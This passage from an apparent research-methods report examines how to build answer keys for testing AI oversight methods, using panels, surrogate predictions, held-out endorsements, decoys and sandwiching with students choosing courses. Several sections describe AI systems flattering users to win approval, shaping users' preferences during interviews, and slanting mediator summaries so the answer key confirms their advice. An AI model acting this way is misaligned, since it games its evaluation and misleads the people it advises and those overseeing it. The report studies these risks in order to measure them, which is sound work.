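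Fishkin is a co-author of that analysis and has an interest in the result, but experiments by other researchers support it. The political scientist Cynthia Farrar and colleagues randomly assigned 3,128 people to 330 discussion groups. According to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, the group's opinion influenced individual opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. The size of the group, how active the moderator was, and whether members learned one another's survey answers made no difference.

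The Colorado groups were like-minded and had to seek a decision, while deliberative polls mix people at random and ask only for individual opinions. Luskin and colleagues think features like these explain why deliberative polls show so little polarization. They also credit the ban on publicly stating a preference during the discussion, but Farrar's result suggests this ban may matter less than the other two features.

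People can polarize little and still reach the wrong opinion. A slanted briefing paper could shift everyone's opinion by the same amount, leaving opinions within each group no more alike than before. Luskin and colleagues define a "full-consideration attitude" as the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they acknowledge that nobody ever observes it.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated the effect of the sessions from that of the briefing papers. At a deliberative poll in New Haven, half of the participants discussed whether towns should share property tax revenue and then discussed the local airport. The other half discussed the issues in reverse order. Everyone answered a questionnaire between the two discussions. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United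 States* reports that at that point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their opinions on it dramatically, while those who had only received the briefing paper had not changed theirs at all. The sessions included questions to experts, so the change may not have come from talking with other participants.

Discussion changed opinions about the airport less than opinions about revenue sharing. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year, compared with seven mentions of revenue sharing. Few people have thought much about whether they would enjoy a bookkeeping class, so discussion could change many choices in the course study.

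### A panel procedure for the course study

To test this, the experimenter randomly assigns 200 of the 400 participants to panels. The other 200 make their last choices alone, as in the original specification. Everyone considers the same ten pairs of courses so that panel members can discuss them together.

1. **Recruitment.** The experimenter forms 20 panels of ten people at random, so that career changers, for example, do not all end up together.
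2. **Briefing materials.** Members work through the specification's course pages and arguments before they meet.
3. **Moderation.** A moderator with a fixed script spends 20 minutes on each pair and makes sure that the panel hears a case for both courses. Members explain what matters to them in a course but do not announce their choices.
4. **Private voting.** Each member chooses alone after the discussion and again a week later. Nobody sees anyone else's answers.
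5. **Replication.** The panels have no contact with one another, and the experimenter assigns moderators to them at random. As in New Haven, half of the panels discuss the first five pairs on the first evening and the other half discuss the last five. All members choose from all ten pairs before the second evening.

The experimenter has to assign the AI system's help to whole panels rather than to individual members. If only half of a panel sees the advice, those members can repeat it to the rest. The two halves might then make the same choices, and the assignment gap would be close to zero even though the advice had influenced everyone.

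Comparing the panels with the 200 people who choose alone shows how much discussion changes the answer key. If 60% of panel members and 50% of the people who choose alone pick Spanish over bookkeeping, the two procedures measure different preferences, but the comparison can't show which procedure is better.

Panels may also suit policy better than personal choices. Voters who discuss refugee policy are all answering the same question, but students choosing a course are each deciding what suits their own life. One member's plan to open a shop is a good reason for her to learn bookkeeping, but it is irrelevant to a member who works in a hospital. The script should therefore have the moderator ask members whether each reason applies to them.

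### The statistical cost of panels

Members of a panel hear the same arguments and the same mistakes, so their answers tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if members of the same panel are no more alike than members of different panels. It is 1 if every panel is unanimous but the panels disagree with one another. The correlation determines how many independent people would provide the same amount of information:

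Effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (panel size − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With 20 panels of ten and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105. If opinion on one pair of courses is evenly divided, the margin of error rises from 6.9 percentage points to 9.6.

| Panels | People | Effective sample size at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 panels of 10 | 200 | 105 |
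| 40 panels of 5 | 200 | 143 |
| 20 panels of 20 | 400 | 138 |
| 40 panels of 10 | 400 | 211 |

Adding panels helps more than enlarging them. At this correlation, 20 panels of any size provide less information than 200 independent people. Smaller panels provide more information per participant, but each participant hears from fewer people. If each panel gives a single group verdict, the experimenter has only 20 results.

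The correlation also helps detect group influence. Because people are assigned to panels at random, the correlation between members' snap judgments should be close to zero. If the correlation between their final choices is 0.1, something they shared after joining the panel probably made their choices more alike, perhaps a good argument, a forceful member or the moderator.

An experimenter needs many panels to see this. Suppose 60% of participants prefer Spanish and discussion has no effect. About nine in ten panels would still have four to eight members who choose Spanish, so two panels could differ widely by chance. Like a retest, the correlation also does not reveal any bias that affects everyone equally.

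### Panels that predict what someone wants

A student who has used the AI system is still influenced by it in any panel she joins. The experimenter could instead ask people who have never seen the system's advice to decide what she would want. Similarly, when a patient cannot communicate, hospitals ask a relative or another surrogate to make the decision the patient would have made.

Researchers have tested how well surrogates do this. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains, nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so most studies use hypothetical cases. A patient says whether they would want, for example, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies with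 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen, or who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, were no more accurate.

Newer work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies involving cognitive impairment, found a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. Two of the older studies it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's preferences or hearing the patient talk about values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know", so an experimenter should not treat a panel's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

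High agreement can also mislead. In one case in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so someone who always guessed "yes" would have done better. Researchers use a statistic called kappa to allow for this:

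Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Nearly all patients and surrogates said yes, so chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement, and kappa is only 0.18. The course study reduces this problem by dropping pairs where almost everyone prefers the same course.

Some errors come from the surrogates' own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Panel members could also fail to put aside their own wishes about courses, and the answer key would then partly record those wishes.

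Combining several predictions helps only if people make different mistakes. If five people are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 81% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 68% of the time. In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) tested 64 families on 24 medical scenarios. Families who decided by discussion or by vote were not substantially more accurate than single surrogates. Relatives may misunderstand the patient in the same way, or the one person who knows better may not speak up.

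Suppose a panel's verdicts match participants' stable preferences 68% of the time. By the formula for an unreliable key, a perfect oversight method would score 68%, and differences between methods would shrink to 36% of their true size. An experiment would need nearly eight times as many participants as with a perfect key.

The damage is worse if the AI system and the panel make the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of participants prefer the more popular course in each pair, and the panel always predicts the popular one. One system also always recommends the popular course. Another learns about each participant and is right 90% of the time, whichever course they prefer.

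| System | Matches the participants | Matches the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the popular course | 60% | 100% |
| Learns about each participant | 90% | 58% |

The panel's key would rank the worse system first. Even a larger sample would not correct this.

An experimenter who still wants a predictive panel could run it as follows:

1. **Recruitment.** Panels consist of five people who have had no contact with the AI system. Friends know more about the student, but may have a stake in her free evenings. Strangers know less, but the experimenter can assign them to students at random.
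2. **Briefing materials.** The panel receives the course pages and an interview with the student about her work, interests and plans. The interview takes place before she uses the AI system.
3. **Moderation.** The moderator keeps the panel to the question of what the student would choose under the specified conditions. Members may think another course would be better for her, but that is a different question.
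4. **Private voting.** Members write down a prediction before and after the discussion, and also say which course they would choose for themselves.
5. **Replication.** A second panel works from the same materials without contact with the first.

If panel members who like Spanish predict Spanish more often than others do for the same students, they are projecting their own preferences. The two panels could also agree and both be wrong, since both might assume that a retired man would not want to learn bookkeeping. The experimenter should therefore also ask panels to predict the choices of people who have never used the AI system, then compare the predictions with what those people choose. Like the experts in sandwiching, panel members judge from outside, but they are not necessarily experts on the student.

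### AI mediators

AI systems can now take part in running a deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group of people might agree on. It works in four steps:

1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a public question.
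2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects one by combining the predicted rankings.
4. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised one.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to converge during the deliberation. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used related methods outside the laboratory, in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*. About 138 people took part, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with each of the resulting statements.

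Convergence is useful when a group needs a common position, but an experimenter has to know what caused it before using the result as an answer key. Suppose the AI system under test gives too much weight to certificates. It recommends bookkeeping as an adviser, and when it also mediates a panel, it puts the certificate first in its summary of the discussion. Members who read the summary then choose bookkeeping, and the key appears to confirm the advice. This could happen even if every sentence in the summary were true. A mediator like the Habermas Machine also predicts what people will prefer, which is close to the ability the course study is supposed to test.

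Using a mediator from another company would keep the tested system from helping to write its own answer key, but two language models trained on similar text may share leanings. An automated moderator that only keeps time and decides who speaks next has fewer ways to influence panel members than one that writes summaries. Fishkin and colleagues describe automated moderators for online video discussions. Such moderators would also make it cheaper to run many panels.

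The experimenter could measure a mediator's influence by randomly giving ten panels an AI mediator and ten a human moderator. With a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same panel, each set of ten panels would provide as much information as about 53 independent people. The margin of error on the difference between the two sets would be about 19 percentage points for a single pair, and at best about 6 points for the average over ten pairs. A study this small could easily miss an influence larger than the differences between the oversight methods, so it is safer to keep AI mediators out of the answer key.

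### Decisions that belong to a group

A panel is the right target when the decision belongs to a group. Suppose the college can afford one new course and wants to know which one its students would choose on reflection. No single student's preference settles this, and discussion is a reasonable way for students to take one another's needs into account. Members may converge because they have listened to one another, so convergence is not necessarily a fault. Fishkin's defence of opinions that later fade is also stronger here, because the college needs a recommendation from people who have just considered the matter.

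The specification has to say whose decision counts and how a panel reaches it. Members may still disagree after careful reflection, and a majority vote can produce a different answer from a search for consensus. Quiet members, slanted briefing papers and an AI system that has advised the panel all remain concerns.

A person may also want other people to decide for her. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 older people in person to rank six ways of making a hypothetical medical decision for a patient who could not communicate. A surrogate chosen by the patient came first, followed by a family discussion and then a family vote. A doctor's decision and a statistical prediction were among the least popular. If someone has authorised her family to decide, their decision has authority even when it differs from what she would have chosen. An experimenter can then score an AI system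 against the family's decision, but the score does not measure how well the system matches her own preference.

For a collective decision, the experimenter still needs many panels, because each panel gives only one verdict. If 14 of 20 panels of students recommend a pottery course, an estimated 70% of such panels would recommend it, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

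## Using held-out endorsements as the answer key

Held-out endorsements require only more cases from the same person, whereas delayed judgments take months and panels require many people. For example, the AI system learns what a student wants from her verdicts on some pairs of courses and predicts her verdicts on others, and the experimenter counts how many predictions match. The system and the oversight method must not have used the second set of cases in any way.

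In the course study, the experimenter could hold out four of a participant's ten pairs, chosen at random, and let the system learn from the other six. The system could score 100% on those six by storing the participant's answers. To predict the other four, it has to infer the reasons for the answers, such as a dislike of homework. No course should appear in both sets. An experimenter who adjusts the method after seeing its results on the four pairs can no longer treat those pairs as held out, and needs new ones for the final test.

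### Interviews that predict later choices

An early study with this design used interviews instead of past choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, question people for up to five minutes. The interviews covered which online articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The researchers called the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Depending on the group, the model asked participants to judge examples it had made up, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open-ended ones. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Participants and the model then judged new cases independently, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each participant's answers.

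The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. The model generally made better predictions after an interview than with no information about the person, although for email addresses only one of the three interview styles reliably helped. Interviews also led to better predictions than the written paragraphs did in 6 of 10 settings. The paragraphs about email addresses slightly worsened the model's predictions, perhaps because people did not know their own rules. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

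Later researchers have tried to help people work out their preferences during the interview. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what counts as "respectful" behaviour for a simulated agent that gathers apples in orchards owned by different agents. The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant watches a few varied examples and explains whether the agent is being respectful in each.
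2. A language model suggests which features the participant seems to rely on, and others to consider.
3. The participant responds, and may revise the earlier explanations.
4. The model asks about the example it is least sure of, then uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

This personal model matched participants' later labels 68% of the time, on a measure that weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally. A version without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65% and 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79% on those dilemmas, but the same kind of network reached only 59% in the apple study. A reflective interview seems most useful when people's standards differ widely and each person has labelled few examples.

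Some newer methods have not yet been tested on people. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines an interview with a statistical method for choosing the next question, but tests it only on simulated investors.

### Fresh choices and endorsements

The experimenter can collect a verdict on a held-out pair in two ways. For a fresh choice, the student picks Spanish or bookkeeping without seeing the system's prediction. For an endorsement, she sees the prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and says whether she agrees.

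A fresh choice is a stronger test than an endorsement. She makes it without seeing the prediction, so the prediction cannot influence her answer. If she tends to agree with whatever is on the screen, that raises the system's score for endorsements but not for fresh choices. She also has to favour one course over the other, whereas she might endorse either of two acceptable courses.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used both measures in the same experiments. About 450 people chose between films and another 450 between responses to moral dilemmas, with each person making 20 choices. A statistical model learned each person's preferences for features such as emotional depth or action. After each choice, some participants saw what the model would infer from it, in plain English, and could keep or remove each inference. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted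 the model to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the missing one, and repeated this for every choice.

For films, removing inferences did not make the predictions more accurate. Estimated accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Yet participants preferred the description of their tastes that included their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate, perhaps because they liked a description they had helped to write. The comparison isn't perfect, because participants rated the version that ran during the experiment, while the accuracy figure comes from settings the researchers selected later. In the three other conditions with corrections, both accuracy and approval improved. So endorsements often match changes in accuracy, but an experimenter who had only endorsements would have counted the film corrections as a success.

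Sometimes a fresh choice is impossible, as when the AI system drafts a study plan for the term. The student can't be expected to have the same plan in mind already, but she can compare it with another plan without knowing where either came from. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a similar comparison with 960 people. Half role-played an assigned person, and the others used their own preferences. They compared the model's standard answer with answers selected for them and, separately, with answers selected at random. The second comparison gives a baseline for answers chosen without any knowledge of the person.

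### What holding out leaves in place

Holding out cases stops a system from scoring well by memorising answers, but it does not make the answers more considered. If students choose by course title alone and overlook how many evenings each class takes, they make the same mistake in the six pairs the system learns from and the four it has to predict.

If knowing about the evenings would change 30% of the students' choices, a system that copied their mistake perfectly would match 100% of the held-out verdicts but only 70% of their informed choices. A system that predicted their informed choices perfectly would match only 70% of the held-out verdicts. The second system would therefore score lower on this answer key, even though it better predicts what the students would choose if informed, and adding more held-out pairs would not fix this.

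The two sets of answers may share a bias even when a long gap separates them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The researchers had trained one model to adapt to each person's earlier ratings and another on everyone's ratings combined. Participants held new conversations with both of these models, as well as an untrained version and one given a description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

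Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but training had also made these models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short evaluations, although the traits may harm them in the long run. The conversations were new and the models anonymous, so memorised answers and brand names cannot explain the result. But if people reward flattery both in the training ratings and in the test, a model that learns to flatter them will pass. The personal model did only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's ratings, so a good score may come largely from predicting the average person.

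### Defending a choice nobody made

An endorsement is especially weak evidence if people will approve almost anything an experimenter presents to them as their own view. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

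Participants objected at the time in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in a later interview, they noticed at most 26% of them. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Independent raters found that the reasons people gave for choices they had not made were as detailed, confident and emotional as the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

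Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of judgments developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of each person's pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. They objected in 18 of these 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

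| What the justification drew on | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The participant said the answer was not the one selected | 9% |
| Details of the answer originally selected | 34.5% |
| Details of the substituted answer | 21% |
| Only general praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of the trials, then, people still had their original choice in mind but did not object to the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), who challenge the idea of choice blindness in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, conclude that people who don't object are often reluctant to speak up, rather than unaware of what they chose. They swapped people's choices of photographs and measured their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened in swapped trials whether or not the participant objected, and some participants said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them.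 Some of the comparisons involve few people, since only 11 in the first experiment had usable data for unreported swaps.

Either explanation is a problem for an answer key, because an error that nobody objects to is recorded as approval. A button marked "this is not what I chose" may be enough if people notice errors and keep quiet, but it won't help if they don't notice them. Students would probably notice if a form said they had chosen bookkeeping instead of Spanish, but they might not notice a subtler change, such as a summary that overstates how much they care about certificates.

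The swaps in the human experiment came after participants had chosen, so they do not show how often people's choices are wrong. In a separate test, Wu studied how wrong labels affect a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score AI answers. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then tested a smaller and a larger reward model on held-out pairs with their original labels. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the smaller model's average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

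Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. When half of the labels were reversed, and so carried no information, a model's picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Models learned almost nothing when the labels were reversed on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, but still learned most of what they could when the labels were reversed on the easiest 30%. Choices between courses include many close comparisons, so a good held-out score is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

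### Flattery and approval

An AI system can also earn endorsements through sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic system more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue talking to. Those who picked it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen system had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

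More flattery does not always bring higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. About 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

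People nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. The versions made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails or to how often people changed their opinions. Endorsements would therefore tend to penalise a system that tells a student she has underestimated the homework for Spanish, even if she needs to know it. Warning her about flattery may not be enough to fix this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic system without reducing its effect on them.

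### Interviews that change the preference

A system can raise its score for predicting a student's choices by making her easier to predict. If the interviewer keeps asking about certificates, she may start to care about them, and the system will correctly predict that she prefers bookkeeping.

Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing, for each test case, the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences. But opposite effects could have cancelled out, the groups were small, and writing a paragraph may itself change what people want.

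Blair and colleagues have more direct evidence of influence. Five of the 21 participants in the apple study reconsidered their definition of respect after the language model suggested other features. This was partly the aim of the interview, which was meant to help people reflect. But participants labelled the test cases afterwards, so the conversation may have changed the answer key. The reflective model, unlike the comparison model, had access to that conversation, so some of its 9-point lead may come from predicting labels that the conversation had helped to shape.

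*Beyond expert users* describes how this can happen in its model of a user. The user starts with preferences about only some features of a product and forms others as the conversation brings them up. At the end, the user judges the recommendation only by the features they have preferences about. An assistant that never mentions class size therefore can't be marked down for recommending a crowded class.

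People may also adopt an AI system's description of them. In *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 18 people rated their own ability to cope with problems and took part in an AI interview on the same questions. The system derived ratings from the interview, and participants then saw both sets, labelled by source. Where the ratings differed, they chose the AI system's in 38 of 72 cases and kept their own in 31. Some said the interview had reminded them of abilities they had played down, and others said the AI system was more objective. Remembering an ability is a good reason to change a rating, but accepting the system's rating as more objective may be deference. Because participants knew which ratings came from the AI system, the experiment cannot show how much each reason contributed.

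The experimenter can measure the interview's influence by interviewing everyone but randomly assigning half of the participants to make their held-out choices before the interview and half after it. Suppose the system predicts 68% of the earlier choices and 77% of the later ones. The 9-point difference shows that the interview brought people's choices closer to the system's predictions, but it doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

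### Four remedies and their costs

**Blinding the source** means that participants judge recommendations without knowing whether an AI system, a member of staff or a coin toss produced them. This stops them from deferring to a particular source, but participants in *PRISM-X* still rewarded flattery even though they didn't know which model was which. The experimenter should therefore also remove the explanations or have staff rewrite them in a standard form. Both steps make the experiment less realistic, because in ordinary use people know they are talking to an AI system and read its explanations in its own words.

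An experiment should include **decoy endorsements**, which ask a participant to approve a recommendation that the experimenter has deliberately altered. Wu's swapped answers are a useful model, but the form should call a decoy "a recommendation", never "your choice". In experiments Wu cites, people who accepted a swapped choice carried it over into later choices or voting intentions. Decoys use up verdicts, and participants need an explanation afterwards. Johansson and colleagues point out that people who catch one trick start looking for others. The experimenter can avoid deception by announcing that some recommendations are wrong, but people will then read them more carefully than they normally would.

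**Experimenters can collect verdicts before any AI contact.** Participants work through the held-out pairs under the full specification, with its pages and arguments, and only then meet the interviewer, so the AI system cannot influence their choices. This takes at least 20 minutes for four pairs, and the experimenter has to keep the choices from the system. It also gives the system no credit for helping participants discover something they care about, which may be the most valuable part of the interview.

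**Varying the wording** can reveal a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Half the participants answer "Would Spanish suit you better than bookkeeping?" and the other half answer "Would bookkeeping suit you better than Spanish?" If everyone has a preference and answers accurately, the shares who say yes should add up to about 100%. If 62% say yes to the first question and 53% to the second, the extra 15 points suggest this tendency. But the method reveals the bias only in the group, not in individual participants, and each version of the question gets only half the sample.

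For the course study, fresh choices made before any contact with AI are the best main answer key. The experimenter can use endorsements as a second measure, with decoys to test how informative that approval is.

### Decoys that reveal indiscriminate approval

Suppose the college tests two AI systems, each with its own group of 400 participants. One system writes warm, complimentary recommendations and the other writes plain ones. Each participant sees a recommendation for each of four held-out pairs of courses and says whether they endorse it. A random half of the recommendations are genuine. The rest are decoys, in which the same system recommends the other course in the same style.

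| | Warm system | Plain system |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recommendations endorsed | 85% | 82% |
| Decoys endorsed | 65% | 28% |

Without decoys, the warm system would appear slightly better. To interpret the second row, let s be the share of verdicts in which people endorse whatever they see. In the remaining verdicts, people endorse only the course they prefer, and the system's genuine recommendation is right with probability q. Then:

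Genuine endorsed = s + (1 − s) × q

Decoys endorsed = s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Solving for s and q gives:

s = genuine endorsed + decoys endorsed − 1

q = 1/2 + (genuine endorsed − decoys endorsed) / (2 × (1 − s))

For the warm system, s is 0.85 + 0.65 − 1, or 50%, and q is 70%. For the plain system, s is 10% and q is 80%. Half of the verdicts on the warm system were indiscriminate. When people did discriminate, the warm system was right less often than the plain one.

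Because of the correction, endorsements with decoys need roughly three times as many verdicts as fresh choices for the same precision. With 1,600 independent verdicts, the margin of error on the warm system's 70% is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points for the same number of fresh choices.

The calculation also assumes that the decoys are as well written as the genuine recommendations. If the decoys are clumsier, people may reject them for their style, and s will be too low. If some people reject everything, they cancel out some of those who approve everything. A student who would be happy with either course may sincerely endorse both recommendations. The experimenter can identify such students by asking people who endorse a decoy to choose again, with a "no preference" option.

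Decoys cannot expose a mistake that makes people prefer the wrong course. If students wrongly believe that Spanish meets once a week, they may endorse every genuine recommendation of Spanish and reject every decoy for bookkeeping, so the decoys would show no indiscriminate approval. Correcting the mistake requires the course pages and the factual questions in the specification.

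## Running sandwiching with the participant as the expert

Sandwiching needs an expert to judge the result. No outside specialist can do that when the question is which course a student wants.

A reader who commented on Cotra's post compared sandwiching to a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Cotra's expert would correspond to an owner who also knows contract law, and the reader expected such an owner to end up with a much better contract. The reader also thought that businesses had faced this problem for centuries without solving it.

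In the course study, the student is the equivalent of the expert when she has the pages, arguments and time set out in the specification. She is the weak supervisor when she is in a hurry and has only course titles and one-line descriptions. Another comment on the post suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving people who could do a task too little time or too few facts.

The AI system has more information about the catalogue than the student does when she is in a hurry, but less about her, so it does not rank strictly between the hurried student and the reflective one. In the second pilot, its recommendations matched only 54% of the considered choices of people who had not seen the recommendations. A method of oversight has to combine the student's knowledge with the system's, as the owner and the lawyer combine theirs.

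A third reader doubted that sandwiching on medical advice would teach researchers much about values. People largely agree on how to judge medical advice, the reader argued, but not on what it means for an AI system to do good things. Using the participant as the expert avoids part of this objection, because two students can want different courses without either being wrong. The rest still applies, since reasonable people could disagree about the conditions in the specification.

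### The protocol

The study keeps the 400 participants, the ten pairs of courses and the conditions in the specification.

1. **Snap judgments.** Participants choose from all ten pairs, with 20 seconds for each, and rate how sure they are.
2. **Random assignment of pairs.** A computer picks five of each participant's pairs for AI help. The other five are the unaided pairs.
3. **Choices under a time limit.** Participants get three minutes for every pair. They can question the AI system about the five assisted pairs, but have only the one-line descriptions for the others. Equal time matters, because otherwise the AI system would get credit for the extra minutes.
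4. **No feedback.** Participants decide for themselves when to trust the AI system's help. Bowman and colleagues showed people the right answer after each question, but here the answer doesn't exist yet.
5. **Considered choices.** A week later, participants choose from all ten pairs under the full specification, without the AI system and without seeing their earlier answers.
6. **Scoring.** The experimenter counts how often the assisted and unaided choices match the considered ones.

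As with held-out endorsements, neither the AI system nor anyone still adjusting the method may see the considered choices. Cotra endorsed a similar rule in the comments, that no data from the experts should enter training.

### Carry-over between conditions

Carry-over is the effect that one condition has on the next when the same person goes through both. Some drug trials give each patient two treatments in turn, with a gap for the first to wear off. A gap may not prevent carry-over here, because a student who learns in the first condition that Spanish meets twice a week may still remember it in the second.

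Carry-over is a problem in either order. If the student uses the AI system first, its advice may still influence her a week later, when she is supposed to be the independent expert. If she makes her considered choice first, she is no longer an uninformed supervisor when she uses the AI system. Three methods can reduce the problem, but each has a drawback.

**Different cases for each condition.** The protocol divides the ten pairs into assisted and unaided ones, so a student never has to choose between Spanish and bookkeeping both with the AI system and without it under the same time limit. However, each condition then gets only half of the pairs, and some learning carries over between conditions. If the AI system persuades her that certificates matter, she may look for certificates in the unaided pairs too, so the experimenter should randomise which set comes first. A more serious limitation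 is that dividing the pairs does not keep the answer key independent of the assisted choices, because an assisted choice between Spanish and bookkeeping still has to be scored against a considered choice between the same two courses.

**Matched participants.** The experimenter could pair each student with someone of similar age, work and interests who never uses the AI system, and use that person's considered choices as the key. This removes carry-over, but the key then records what somebody else wants. If 70% of pairs share the same stable preference, even a perfect method would match the key only about 65% of the time, given the error rate from the retest. Differences between methods would be only 40% as large as with the student's own key, so the study would need about six times as many participants. The matched key would also favour an AI system that recommends whatever people of the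 student's type usually choose.

Groups are more useful than matched individuals for detecting a shift. Suppose 45% of people without AI contact choose bookkeeping after full consideration, while 60% of a randomly assigned group choose it with AI help. At least 15% of the second group must then have chosen differently than they would have on reflection without AI. But if both figures were 45%, many individual choices could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

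The student could make her considered choices before any contact with the AI system, then return two months later for the session under a time limit. The AI system can't affect the key, because the experimenter has already recorded it. But she will have read the course pages, and her choices on the unaided pairs will show how much she remembers. If those choices now match the key 75% of the time instead of 62%, the room for improvement below the 89% ceiling falls from 27 points to 14. She may also have changed her mind over the two months, which would make a helpful AI system look worse.

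The first remedy is the best basis for the course study, with an extra group added to check the key. This group is another 200 randomly assigned people who make only the considered choices and never use the AI system, so the experimenter can measure the assignment gap as in the second pilot. The check can show how much of the score to distrust, though it cannot correct an individual student's answer.

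### Voters who could change their minds

Political scientists have already run experiments in which the same person makes a choice twice, once in a hurry and once with better information. In *Voting Correctly* (1997), Lau and Redlawsk proposed judging voters by whether they choose the candidate they would have chosen with full information.

Lau and Redlawsk (2001) describe their experiments in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*. They ran mock presidential elections with invented candidates, so nobody had prior knowledge of them. In a typical primary campaign, which lasted 22 minutes, headings such as a candidate's position on defence spending scrolled down a computer screen, with only six visible at once. Participants clicked on a heading to read more, but the list kept moving while they read, and 20-second advertisements sometimes took over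 the screen. Participants voted at the end of the campaign.

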